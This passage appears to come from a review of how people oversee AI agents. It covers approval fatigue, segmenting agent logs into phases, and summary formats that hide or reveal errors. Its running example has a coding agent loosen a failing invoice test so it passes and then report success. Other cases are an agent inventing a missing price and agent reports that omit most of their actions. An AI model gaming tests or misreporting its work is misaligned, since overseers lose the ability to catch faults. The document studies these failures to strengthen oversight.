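More expertise would probably help, but it wouldn't prevent every mistake. The advanced programmers in the silent-defect study still failed to resolve 43% of the defects, and 51% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied 50 experienced analysts who worked through a data set with an AI agent and then recommended a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option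 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

When asked to justify their choices, 77% of these analysts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They did not miss an error, because neither option was wrong. It can be sensible to accept a good argument, and they might have resisted a bad one. Still, an agent that explained why the invoice test was "too strict" might persuade an experienced programmer in the same way, and she might later remember the reasoning as her own.

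### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Telling people to concentrate won't solve much if they approve harmful steps because of how agents ask for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing current agents wears down the abilities people need to do it.

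They argue that the user wants to finish her own task but also has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces more material than she can follow and keeps asking for her approval, so she stops paying attention to what she approves. Over time, she also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases where it fails.

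Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users will then examine later plans even less carefully.

The evidence for these steps varies. The testers' low detection rate supports the claim about approval prompts, with the reservations already given. The claim about lost skill is more speculative, because much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from studies of other uses of AI, such as one of brain activity in people writing essays. In the silent-defect study, people with more experience of agents were no worse at resolving defects. That is some evidence against the claim, but a single session can't show how a person's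 skill changes over several years. The paper predicts the feedback loop but doesn't measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions, and agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The silent-defect study gives some evidence that people can adapt, since participants resolved nearly twice the share of defects after seeing their results on three tasks. But few people get such feedback at work. If the programmer approves action 47, she won't learn of her mistake until a customer complains about an invoice.

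The paper proposes that organisations could provide that feedback by planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a canary. If a reviewer missed one, the organisation could give her a break, further training or a different task. Canaries would also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert, but they would take up time that reviewers could spend on real work.

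Other proposals include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, and grouping related actions so users can review them together. In the invoice run, grouping might have helped by showing the programmer the test change next to the code changes. When an agent stops to ask also matters, because a well-designed request can still come at a bad moment.

### When skipping a check makes sense

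Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues take a more sympathetic view of people who don't check everything. Some of the developers they interviewed reviewed the agent's plan and then assumed the agent had followed it. Others trusted the agent when it used a library or programming language they didn't know. The researchers call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", because people with limited time have to settle for good enough review. One developer read every line of code that other people would depend on, and another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

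Reading everything an agent writes would often be impractical. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

Whether a programmer should check each permission prompt depends on how much damage a harmful command could do. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful command, and a 15-second check catches half of those commands. Checking 1,000 prompts takes a little over four hours, so catching one harmful command takes more than eight hours on average. It makes sense to skip the checks if a typical mistake takes an hour to fix, but not if a mistake could wipe out a customer database. In that case, the programmer should check every prompt, or at least every command that deletes something.

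People who skip checks for this reason would presumably check more when more is at stake. Participants in the silent-defect study said they would, and one explained that the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The survey by Wu and colleagues only partly supports this. Only 21% of developers said they often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven action types less carefully than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one action type without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

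Knowing about such problems probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, which could explain the difference, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, the difference would be surprising if people mainly skipped checks after weighing the risks.

The case for skipping checks is strongest when a mistake is easy to notice and undo. Action 47 is easy to undo, since the programmer only has to restore one line of the test. But she has to notice it first, and the agent has removed the usual sign of trouble, a failing test. People in the silent-defect study were confident when they handed in faulty code, so she might not feel that she was taking a risk.

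## Dividing a trajectory into phases by algorithm

A screen that shows the programmer five phases instead of 60 actions needs software that can find the phases. The invoice example has labelled phases, but a real log is just a list of actions and results. The table gives the main ways to find the boundaries between phases.

| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
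| Prediction error | A stream of actions or video frames | Predict the next item and measure how wrong the prediction was | A boundary at each spike in the error | Too many boundaries |
| Change points | A short description of each action, converted to numbers | Compare the actions just before each point with those just after it | A boundary where the two sets differ most | Brief actions disappear into the phase around them |
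| Language model | The log as text, often shortened | Instruct the model to mark where the agent's focus shifts | Boundaries, usually with a title for each phase | Phases larger or smaller than people would choose |

### Spikes in prediction error

Psychologists think that people see event boundaries partly where their predictions fail, and software can use the same signal. A model predicts each step from the steps before it, and the software marks a boundary when the prediction is unusually bad. Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur (2022), in *Predictive Event Segmentation and Representation with Neural Networks*, set the threshold like this:

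threshold = average recent error + θ × spread of recent errors

The designer chooses θ (theta). It is easier to see what θ does if each action has a score that can be compared with it directly:

score = (error − average error) / spread

An action starts a new phase if its score is higher than θ. The next table applies this to 11 actions from the invoice run. The errors are invented, with an average of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5. Both stay fixed here to keep the arithmetic simple, whereas Basgol and colleagues' model keeps updating them.

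| Action | What the agent does | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Edits the invoice code | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| 40 | Edits the invoice code | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| 41 | Starts running tests | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 42 | Runs another test | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 43 | Runs another test | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| 44 | Switches to a different group of tests | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 45 | Runs another test | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 46 | Runs the invoice test, which fails | 3.0 | 2.0 |
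| 47 | Loosens the invoice test | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 48 | Runs the invoice test, which passes | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 49 | Runs another test | 1.9 | −0.2 |

The threshold θ determines how finely the algorithm divides the trajectory. With θ at 3, the only boundary is at action 41, where the agent stops editing and starts testing. Lowering θ to 1.5 adds boundaries at actions 44 and 46, which divide the testing into smaller parts.

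Action 47 stays inside a phase at both settings, because the model would predict an edit after a failed test. Lowering θ to 0.5 would put a boundary at action 47, but it would be the fourth in seven actions, and the programmer would have no reason to look at it more closely than at the others.

The score measures how surprising an action is, not how much it matters. A designer could fix this by adding points for certain consequences, such as 4 points for any edit that stops a test from detecting the original fault. Software could check for such edits by running the edited test on the original code. The invoice test failed on that code during actions 21 to 28, so if it now passes, it no longer detects the fault. Action 47 would then score 4.8 and start a new phase even with θ at 3. The same check would flag an agent that had rightly corrected a faulty test, but the programmer could quickly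 see the difference. A bigger limitation is that the designer must anticipate each kind of harmful consequence.

This method often marks too many boundaries. In *EASE*, Chen, Kundu and colleagues (2025) used prediction errors to divide up what a robot saw as it followed people around an office. Marking every peak in the error produced too many boundaries, so they combined the errors over 30 frames, or about a second of video. They compared the results with boundaries marked by three annotators. EASE found 48% of the human boundaries to within half a second, but only 15% of the boundaries it marked matched a human one. A version trained partly on rewards from a simulator marked fewer boundaries, and 38% of them matched, but it found only 28% of the human ones.

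### Change points in embeddings

*AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early tool that divides up the activity of AI agents by detecting lasting changes instead of surprises. The tool was designed for simulated worlds such as Reverie, a small town where 25 agents go about their daily lives. A language model first writes a short description of what an agent is doing at each moment. A second model converts each description into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.

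AgentLens then slides two neighbouring windows along the sequence. At each point, it calculates how much more uniform the embeddings are within each window than across both. This difference is large when an agent has been doing one thing and then settles into another.

AgentLens divides the stretch of time on the screen into a fixed number of segments, which Lu and colleagues set to ten in their experiments. When a user zooms in, the tool divides the visible stretch again, giving finer segments. In one example with the number set to five, one segment of a writer's morning was "dedicated writing", which the method then divided into five smaller parts, such as gathering ideas and brainstorming. A fixed number is easy to understand, but a tool set to ten segments will look for ten even if the agent did only three different things.

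The method is meant to ignore brief changes. Lu and colleagues saw short peaks in the data when an agent formed a memory or noticed an object, and they treated these as small parts of what the agent was already doing. This makes sense for a simulated town, but it would hide action 47, a single edit among test runs. Suppose each window holds five actions, all edits have the same embedding, all test runs have the same embedding, and the similarity between an edit and a test run is 0.5, where 1 means identical. The AgentLens formula then gives a gain of 2.5 between actions 40 and 41, where editing gives way to testing, but only 0.1 on either side of action 47, because one edit among nine test runs makes little difference to the average.

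Lu and colleagues evaluated the tool with two worked scenarios and feedback from 14 users. This can show whether people find the tool useful, but not whether its boundaries match the ones people would choose.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also read the log and mark the boundaries. In *FileGram*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this method in a system that learns people's working habits from what they do with their files. They tested it mainly on 640 simulated runs, averaging 31 actions each, in which an AI agent played users with different habits.

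FileGram shortens each action to about 50 characters and asks a language model for two to five points where the focus shifts. It removes duplicates and invalid answers and keeps at most four boundaries, so a run has at most five episodes. It merges any episode with fewer than three actions into the one before it. If the model's output is unusable, or the run has fewer than three actions, FileGram treats the run as a single episode. It then sends the model a second request for a title and a short account of each episode.

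These rules keep the result tidy, but they would stop action 47 from being a separate phase even if the language model had marked it as one. The five phases of the invoice run already use all four allowed boundaries, and separating action 47 from the tests around it would take two more. Even without that cap, a one-action episode is too short to keep, so the rules would merge it with the tests before it. The model might not mark the action at all, because 50 characters are enough for the name of the edited file but leave little room for the change from a cent to a dollar.

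The cap also makes episodes coarser in longer runs. Five episodes suit a run of 60 actions, but in an overnight run of 4,200 they would average 840 actions each. Liu and colleagues chose a language model because they found that sliding-window methods missed differences between episodes within the same phase. They evaluated FileGram mostly with questions about the users' habits, which doesn't show whether people would divide the runs the same way.

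### How closely machines match people

The best evidence that language models can find human-like boundaries comes from stories. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), Michelmann, Norman and colleagues told GPT-3 to copy three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared the results with the consensus of people who had listened to the same stories and pressed a key at each boundary. They measured disagreement by Hamming distance, which here is the share of sentence breaks where two segmentations differ.

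For a seven-and-a-half-minute story called "Pieman", GPT-3's average distance from the consensus of 205 listeners was 0.261. Individual listeners averaged 0.281 on first hearing, so GPT-3 was slightly closer to the group than a typical member was. On a second hearing, they improved to 0.252, which was not reliably different from GPT-3's 0.246. For a longer story, GPT-3 averaged 0.249 and individual listeners averaged 0.302.

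These distances overstate how well GPT-3 did. They imply that "Pieman" has 94 sentence breaks, and the listeners' consensus marked only 19 boundaries on the first hearing. A program that marked no boundaries would therefore have a distance of about 0.20, which is better than both GPT-3 and the average listener. A fairer test is to shuffle the sentences, which keeps the number of boundaries the same. Only 2.4% of random shuffles came closer to the first-hearing consensus than GPT-3 did, so its match with the listeners was better than chance would explain, though far from perfect.

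GPT-3 also marked too many boundaries, with 139 in a science fiction story where the consensus had 30. Asking for "long" events reduced this to 76, so a single word in the prompt can change how finely a story is divided, much as a threshold does. GPT-3 could also read ahead before deciding where an event ended, which people hearing a story for the first time can't do. Software that marks phases while an agent is still working couldn't look ahead either.

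In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) had 20 people mark large events in three passages from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, and ran GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 on each passage 20 times. To compare marks with a group's, they used a point-biserial correlation, as Sargent and colleagues did for films, but didn't rescale it. This measure doesn't reward marking few boundaries the way Hamming distance does.

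When the researchers set GPT-4 to vary its output little, individual readers' boundaries matched GPT-4's better than they matched other readers'. Another 11 people who saw GPT-4's boundaries marked in the text were confident that those boundaries were real, but were undecided about marks placed in the middle of events. LLaMA 3 marked too many boundaries at every setting. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because its training data could have included the published memoir with its paragraph breaks, which the researchers had removed from the readers' copies.

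Predictive models have done less well on video. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* tested models trained on 18 hours of everyday activities without being told where people saw boundaries. The researchers adjusted the models to mark about as many boundaries as people did at a fine grain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the typical agreement between one person and the group, the version based on uncertainty scored 0.46 and the one based on prediction error scored 0.32.

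A third version, which reconsidered the current event at every step, scored 0.44. But it often marked several boundaries in quick succession, and 36% of the gaps between boundaries were shorter than a second. An oversight screen based on such a model would have to merge boundaries that are close together, which could also remove a short phase that mattered.

Basgol and colleagues tested their model on a video in which moving dots represented a person walking, jumping and doing other everyday things. At a fine grain, the model's boundaries correlated at 0.25 with those of 14 people, while the people's boundaries correlated at 0.39 with one another. At a coarse grain, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.37. These correlations are not on the same scale as the scores in the larger video study, but in both studies the models were well above chance and well below people.

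Like stories and unlike videos, agent logs already consist of separate items, so a boundary can only fall between two of them. If an algorithm places boundaries where people do, its phases are likely to seem natural, but that doesn't show they would expose an action like number 47.

### Logs from coding and browser agents

Some recent work has tested machine boundaries against human ones on agents' own logs. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to divide 405 logs of coding tasks into phases. Codex marked each point where the agent started a different piece of work, then looked for smaller pieces within each one and named each piece with a short phrase such as "diagnose authentication". Unlike FileGram, it had no maximum number of phases or minimum phase length, so it could in principle have marked a single action like number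 47 as a phase.

The researchers compared the results with 2,948 stages that people had marked in the same logs. They used two measures, each running from 0 to 1. Boundary F1 counts a boundary as correct only if it is exactly where a person put one, and both missed and extra boundaries lower the score. B³ F1 measures how closely the software's grouping of actions matches the annotators' grouping. If software placed all four boundaries in the invoice run one action late, its boundary F1 would be 0 but its B³ F1 would still be 0.88.

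| Method | B³ F1 | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Statistical method without a language model | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model reading one turn at a time | 0.650 | 0.257 |
| Grouping by type of action | 0.541 | Not given |

Codex was clearly the best of these at finding the human stages, although it often disagreed about exactly where they began. It made 4,496 marks, about 50% more than the number of human stages, and most of its errors came from dividing a stage too finely. For someone monitoring an agent, this is probably better than merging unrelated work, because they have more phases to read but fewer changes are hidden inside them. Zheng and colleagues don't report how well two annotators agreed, so it is hard to say how much room there was for improvement.

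With the same instructions, Codex made the opposite error on 287 computer-use sessions. It drew larger phases than people had, and its B³ F1 fell to 0.448. A statistical method without a language model scored 0.786, and a simple classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.816. A prompt that works well for coding logs may therefore produce phases of the wrong size for an agent that clicks through programs and web pages.

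Codex read each coding log after the run and could revise its marks. It processed all 405 logs in 37 minutes, with up to four running at once. That is fast enough for reviewing finished work, but the test doesn't show how well Codex would do during a run. The small language model's test was closer to live use because the model read one turn at a time. Its lower score may be due as much to its size as to not seeing later turns.

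Fixed rules take less compute and always give the same result for the same log. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) converts logs from different coding agents into standard actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and derives phases from them. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses text patterns to sort actions into 13 kinds, including clean edits, repeated edits to the same file, and failed and passed tests. Its rules would label actions 46 to 48 "failed test, clean edit, passed test", which looks like a successful repair. If the agent had gone back and properly repaired the invoice code, the rules would have labelled that a repeated edit, making the real repair look more problematic than loosening the test.

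An action's purpose is also hard to infer from its type. Zheng and colleagues found 105 authentication actions across three attempts at one deployment task, and 102 of them were labelled only "run", as were 97 unrelated actions.

The agent can also mark its own phases. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), a coding agent declares each new hypothesis about the cause of a problem, and a phase lasts until the next declaration or the end of the run. The paper divides runs this way to get units for training, but the declarations could also help a monitor. If the invoice agent declared before action 47 that the test was too strict, a new phase would begin where the programmer needed to look, but if it loosened the test without declaring anything, the action would stay inside the previous phase.

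## What summaries help people find and what they hide

Once software has divided an agent's run into phases, it has to describe each phase in a few words and leave out most of what happened. A good summary of the invoice run would let the programmer retell what the agent did and also notice that it loosened the test at action 47. Psychologists have used shortened films to study how people retell events, while computer scientists have studied how people who check agents' work notice problems. The two sets of results favour different kinds of summary.

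### Shortened films and picture stories

In *The cognitive representation of filmic event summaries*, Schwan and Garsoffky (2003) shortened films of two activities in two ways. One kept the event boundaries and cut the middle of each event, and the other did the reverse. Viewers saw more structure in the versions that kept the boundaries, and later recalled them more coherently and comprehensively. Sargent and colleagues cite this work as evidence that cutting event boundaries from a film harms memory more than cutting the stretches between them. However, viewers recalled the boundary versions no more completely than the full film.

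A boundary summary of the invoice run would keep the last action of each phase and the first action of the next. The programmer would see the agent read its last file, start to reproduce the failure, make its first and last edits, run its first and last tests, and begin its report. This sequence would be clear, but it would leave out action 47, which contains the error. A summary that kept the middle three actions of each phase would be harder to follow, but it would include action 47, because the testing phase runs from action 41 to 55 and its middle three actions are 47 to 49. Action 47 falls in the middle only by luck, but the example shows that the summary people remember best may not include the error.

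Small gaps in a story also do little harm, because people fill them in. In an experiment with picture stories, students paged through clips of six pictures at their own speed. In half of the clips, a grey pattern replaced a picture that linked the earlier and later parts. Half of the clips then continued the same story, and the other half switched to a different one. When the story continued, students looked longer at the picture after the gap, presumably to work out what they had missed. When a new story began, the gap made no difference to how long they looked, probably because they had to start over anyway. Students found clips with a gap only slightly harder to understand, but clips that switched stories much harder.

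The grey pattern at least showed the students that something was missing, which most summaries don't do. A line such as "3 actions not shown, including 1 edit" would be an easy way to mark a gap, though nobody seems to have tested whether people would look at the missing actions.

### Clips chosen by importance

Another way to shorten a run is to show the moments when the most is at stake. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tried this with software agents that play a version of the video game Pac-Man. Such an agent learns by trial and error to estimate how many points it will go on to score after each move it could make. The importance of a moment is the gap between its best and worst options:

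importance = estimated value of best move − estimated value of worst move

In an empty corridor, the agent might expect 500 more points if it turns left and 490 if it turns right, so the importance is 10. With a ghost on the left, it might expect 50 and 500, which raises the importance to 450. The program picks the five most important moments from 50 games and shows each in a short clip that includes some of the play before and after it.

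Forty people watched clips from pairs of agents with different amounts of training and chose one to play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with clips chosen for importance as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start could be misleading, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, choosing clips for variety as well as importance helped further when the two agents were close in skill.

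The choice of clips can also distort people's judgement. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) made similar highlights of game-playing agents and found that showing only good or only bad moments could give people wrong expectations. A summary of a coding agent's work that showed only successful actions would have the same problem.

HIGHLIGHTS is now mostly of historical interest for people overseeing agents. It helped people judge an agent's general skill, whereas the programmer wants to know whether one run went wrong. Agents built on language models also don't normally produce a numerical value for every possible action. Even if they did, the formula would work badly for them. A coding agent could delete the whole project at almost any moment, so its worst option would almost always be terrible and almost every moment would look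 important. Amir and Amir recognise this problem with large numbers of possible actions. They also warn that a poor agent may misjudge which moments matter. For example, a coding agent may value loosening a test as highly as repairing the code.

Participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy either. In the first experiment, people were no more confident with important clips than with random ones in the comparison where the important clips helped most. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

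### Three studies of people checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues directly tested summaries of a modern agent's work in three studies with Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to check the agent's work while busy with something else. The tasks were to add a pizza to a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

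Those figures measure how often the person and the agent failed together, so they include errors that people noticed. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was good enough.

Some of the agent's choices were harder to see. For example, it assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. The information was in the trace, but participants found it long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something.

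The second study therefore tested three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes in the order the agent took them. A citation format gave the answer and a brief account of the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third format, called a specification, listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests.

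Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right one in each format, and could open the full trace at any time. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Format | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
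| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart is the closest of the three to a summary by phase, and people recognised the fewest wrong answers with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The list of requirements gave people less of a connected account of the agent's process to approve of, but some wanted that account. One participant said the context felt "very torn apart", and people went back to the full trace eight times with this format, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

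The comparison is suggestive at best. Each format had its own tasks, so the wrong answers in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to spot. People also spent longest with the requirements, and the extra time may have helped them more than the format did. After running the study but before analysing it, the researchers decided to count "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks.

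For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that placed the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the evidence for it. They compared it with a version of the original Magentic-UI screen. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers on each screen, with about five minutes per answer. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two screens.

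People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly on the old screen and 37 of 48 on the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers on each. The small gain came entirely from right answers, because people rejected two of those on the old screen and none on the new one. They caught errors faster with the new screen, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

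The rise in confidence matters because, on the old screen, people's confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Those who accepted a right answer rated their confidence at 5.0, while those who accepted a wrong one rated theirs at 3.6. On the new screen, the figures were 4.7 and 4.8, so a monitor's own doubts would no longer have helped her decide when to look again.

The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account of its own work, so if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely confident. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the screens.

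### How much 12 people can show

The researchers report their results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. Their measure, Hedges' g, is roughly:

g = (average with new screen − average with old screen) / typical spread of results

People who caught an error were 41.2 seconds faster with the new screen, and the typical spread was 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference by the spread gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true effect.

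| Measure | Old screen | New screen | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for correct judgements runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so 12 people were too few to show whether the new screen affects accuracy. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.18 would take about 240 people under common assumptions. The interval for the faster error finding also extends slightly past zero.

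Only the rise in confidence after a missed error has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. That result rests on 22 judgements, some of which probably came from the same people. The researchers also looked at several measures in several subgroups, so one was more likely to stand out by chance. It is reasonable to treat the result as a warning to test for false confidence, but not as an established effect of checklists.

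The percentages in the second study are just as uncertain. With 23 judgements, an observed rate of 39% is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 59%, and an observed rate of 65% with about 45% to 81%. These ranges overlap, and accounting for the small number of tasks and for each person judging several answers would make them wider.

### Why a clear story can hide an error

The film research and the agent research conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Schwan and Garsoffky studied what people remembered of an activity that had gone normally, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied whether people could tell that something had gone wrong. A summary by phase works well for recalling a normal activity because most actions in a phase serve the same goal, so a reader who knows the goal can guess the rest. But the summary can hide an error, because the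 reader may assume the agent took the expected action when it didn't.

Sometimes readers can see the error but don't recognize it. In the aquarium calculation, the agent's plan was sensible, but it invented a price it couldn't find. A summary could include that price and still look reasonable to anyone who didn't ask where it came from. Showing more detail would help readers catch errors that a summary leaves out, but would do little about errors they have already seen and accepted.

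Other experiments suggest that people like summaries that organise the work, whether or not they help with checking. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, ranging from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the reasoning. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct reasoning for faulty reasoning more often in the formats they preferred.

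That is a point against summaries by phase, although the problems in the study took fewer than four steps on average. A programmer can easily read a plain list of four steps, but would have to fit reading a list of 60 actions around other work. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which studied how people diagnose errors in AI reasoning, participants complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to piece together. So the advantage of plain steps may disappear as a run gets longer.

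Summaries may also be of little help to people who can't check the work themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

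| What people saw with the answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 61% | 47% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 56% | 65% | 48% |
| Full reasoning | 60% | 76% | 45% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 58% | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 60% | 68% | 53% |

The summary made little difference. The full reasoning improved overall accuracy, but only because it persuaded people to accept more answers, which helped when the answers were right. With arguments on both sides, accuracy was the same and people accepted fewer wrong answers. These differences are small for groups of 25. The researchers also deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't solve, whereas a programmer can open the code and test it.

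Still, the two-sided format suggests that a summary of an agent's run could usefully include the best reason to doubt the result. For the invoice run, this could be "the agent changed the test that was supposed to check the repair". The difficulty is getting software to find that reason, though the run would often contain evidence of it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something earlier in the trajectory contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

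In the invoice run, the contradicting evidence is in actions 21 to 28. A summary by phase lists that evidence and action 47 in separate entries, so the programmer has to connect them.

### Two summaries of the invoice run

Suppose the original fault made an invoice total three cents too high, and software writes the following summary by phase.

| Phase | Summary |
|---|---|
| Reading code | Read the invoice code and its tests |
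| Reproducing the failure | Ran the invoice test, which failed because the total was three cents too high |
| Editing | Changed how the code rounds tax |
| Running tests | Ran the invoice test and related tests until all passed |
| Reporting | Told the user that the test now passes |

Every line of the summary is true. The programmer can read it in well under a minute and explain most of what the agent did. But the phrase "until all passed" hides the one part that matters, which is the failure at action 46, the change at action 47 and the success at action 48.

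A summary by requirement would group the evidence differently.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice test passes | Met | Action 48 |
| The invoice total is right to the cent | Unknown | The test checked this until action 47, but now accepts anything within a dollar |
| The original fault no longer occurs | Unknown | No check to the cent has succeeded since the fault appeared in actions 21–28 |

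Underneath, it might list one assumption, that "the one-cent limit in the test was too strict". The programmer no longer has to remember the early part of the run, because the last row covers both that part and the later change. She may find it harder to tell in what order things happened or why the agent edited the test, so she would probably want the phases as well.

This second summary looks much better partly because its author knew what had gone wrong. The user asked only for the failing test to be fixed. If the software turned that request into the single requirement "the invoice test passes", it would show a green tick, and the programmer would have even less reason to look further than she had with the phases. The summary exposes the error only if someone or something has recorded that invoices must be right to the cent, and if the summary distinguishes a passing test from a fixed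 fault.

Requirements are best written before the run, when the agent's choices can't influence them. Assumptions have to be listed later, since nobody would think beforehand to rule out a one-dollar tolerance. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked the list of assumptions and sometimes used it to find errors, but they also worried about what a short list might be missing. If the agent writes the list, it can leave out the assumption that caused the problem.

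Some evidence doesn't depend on the agent's account. Ordinary software can compare the files before and after a run and list every changed test, without deciding whether a change was justified. For the invoice run, "1 test changed: allowed error raised from 1 cent to 1 dollar" would help the programmer more than a better description of the testing phase. But this only catches errors that show up as changes to the files. In the aquarium task, an invented price would look like any other number in the answer.

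### What agents report about their own work

Programmers often rely on the message an agent writes when it finishes, a summary that no designer planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with records of what the agents had done. They analysed 355,942 actions from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own projects. The surrounding software logged these actions automatically, so the agent couldn't leave any out.

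A typical session had 59 actions, about as many as the invoice run, and its final report made four claims. Reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means a perfect match for the number of actions of each kind.

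These figures sound worse than they are, because a short report will always score badly on both measures. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions could cover no more than 7% of them, even if one of the claims was "I ran all 15 tests". The reconstruction score has a similar limit, because the model had instructions not to add actions that the report didn't imply. The study does show that people who read only the report see little of the run, and that this was nearly as true when the developer left the agent's code alone as when the developer later changed it.

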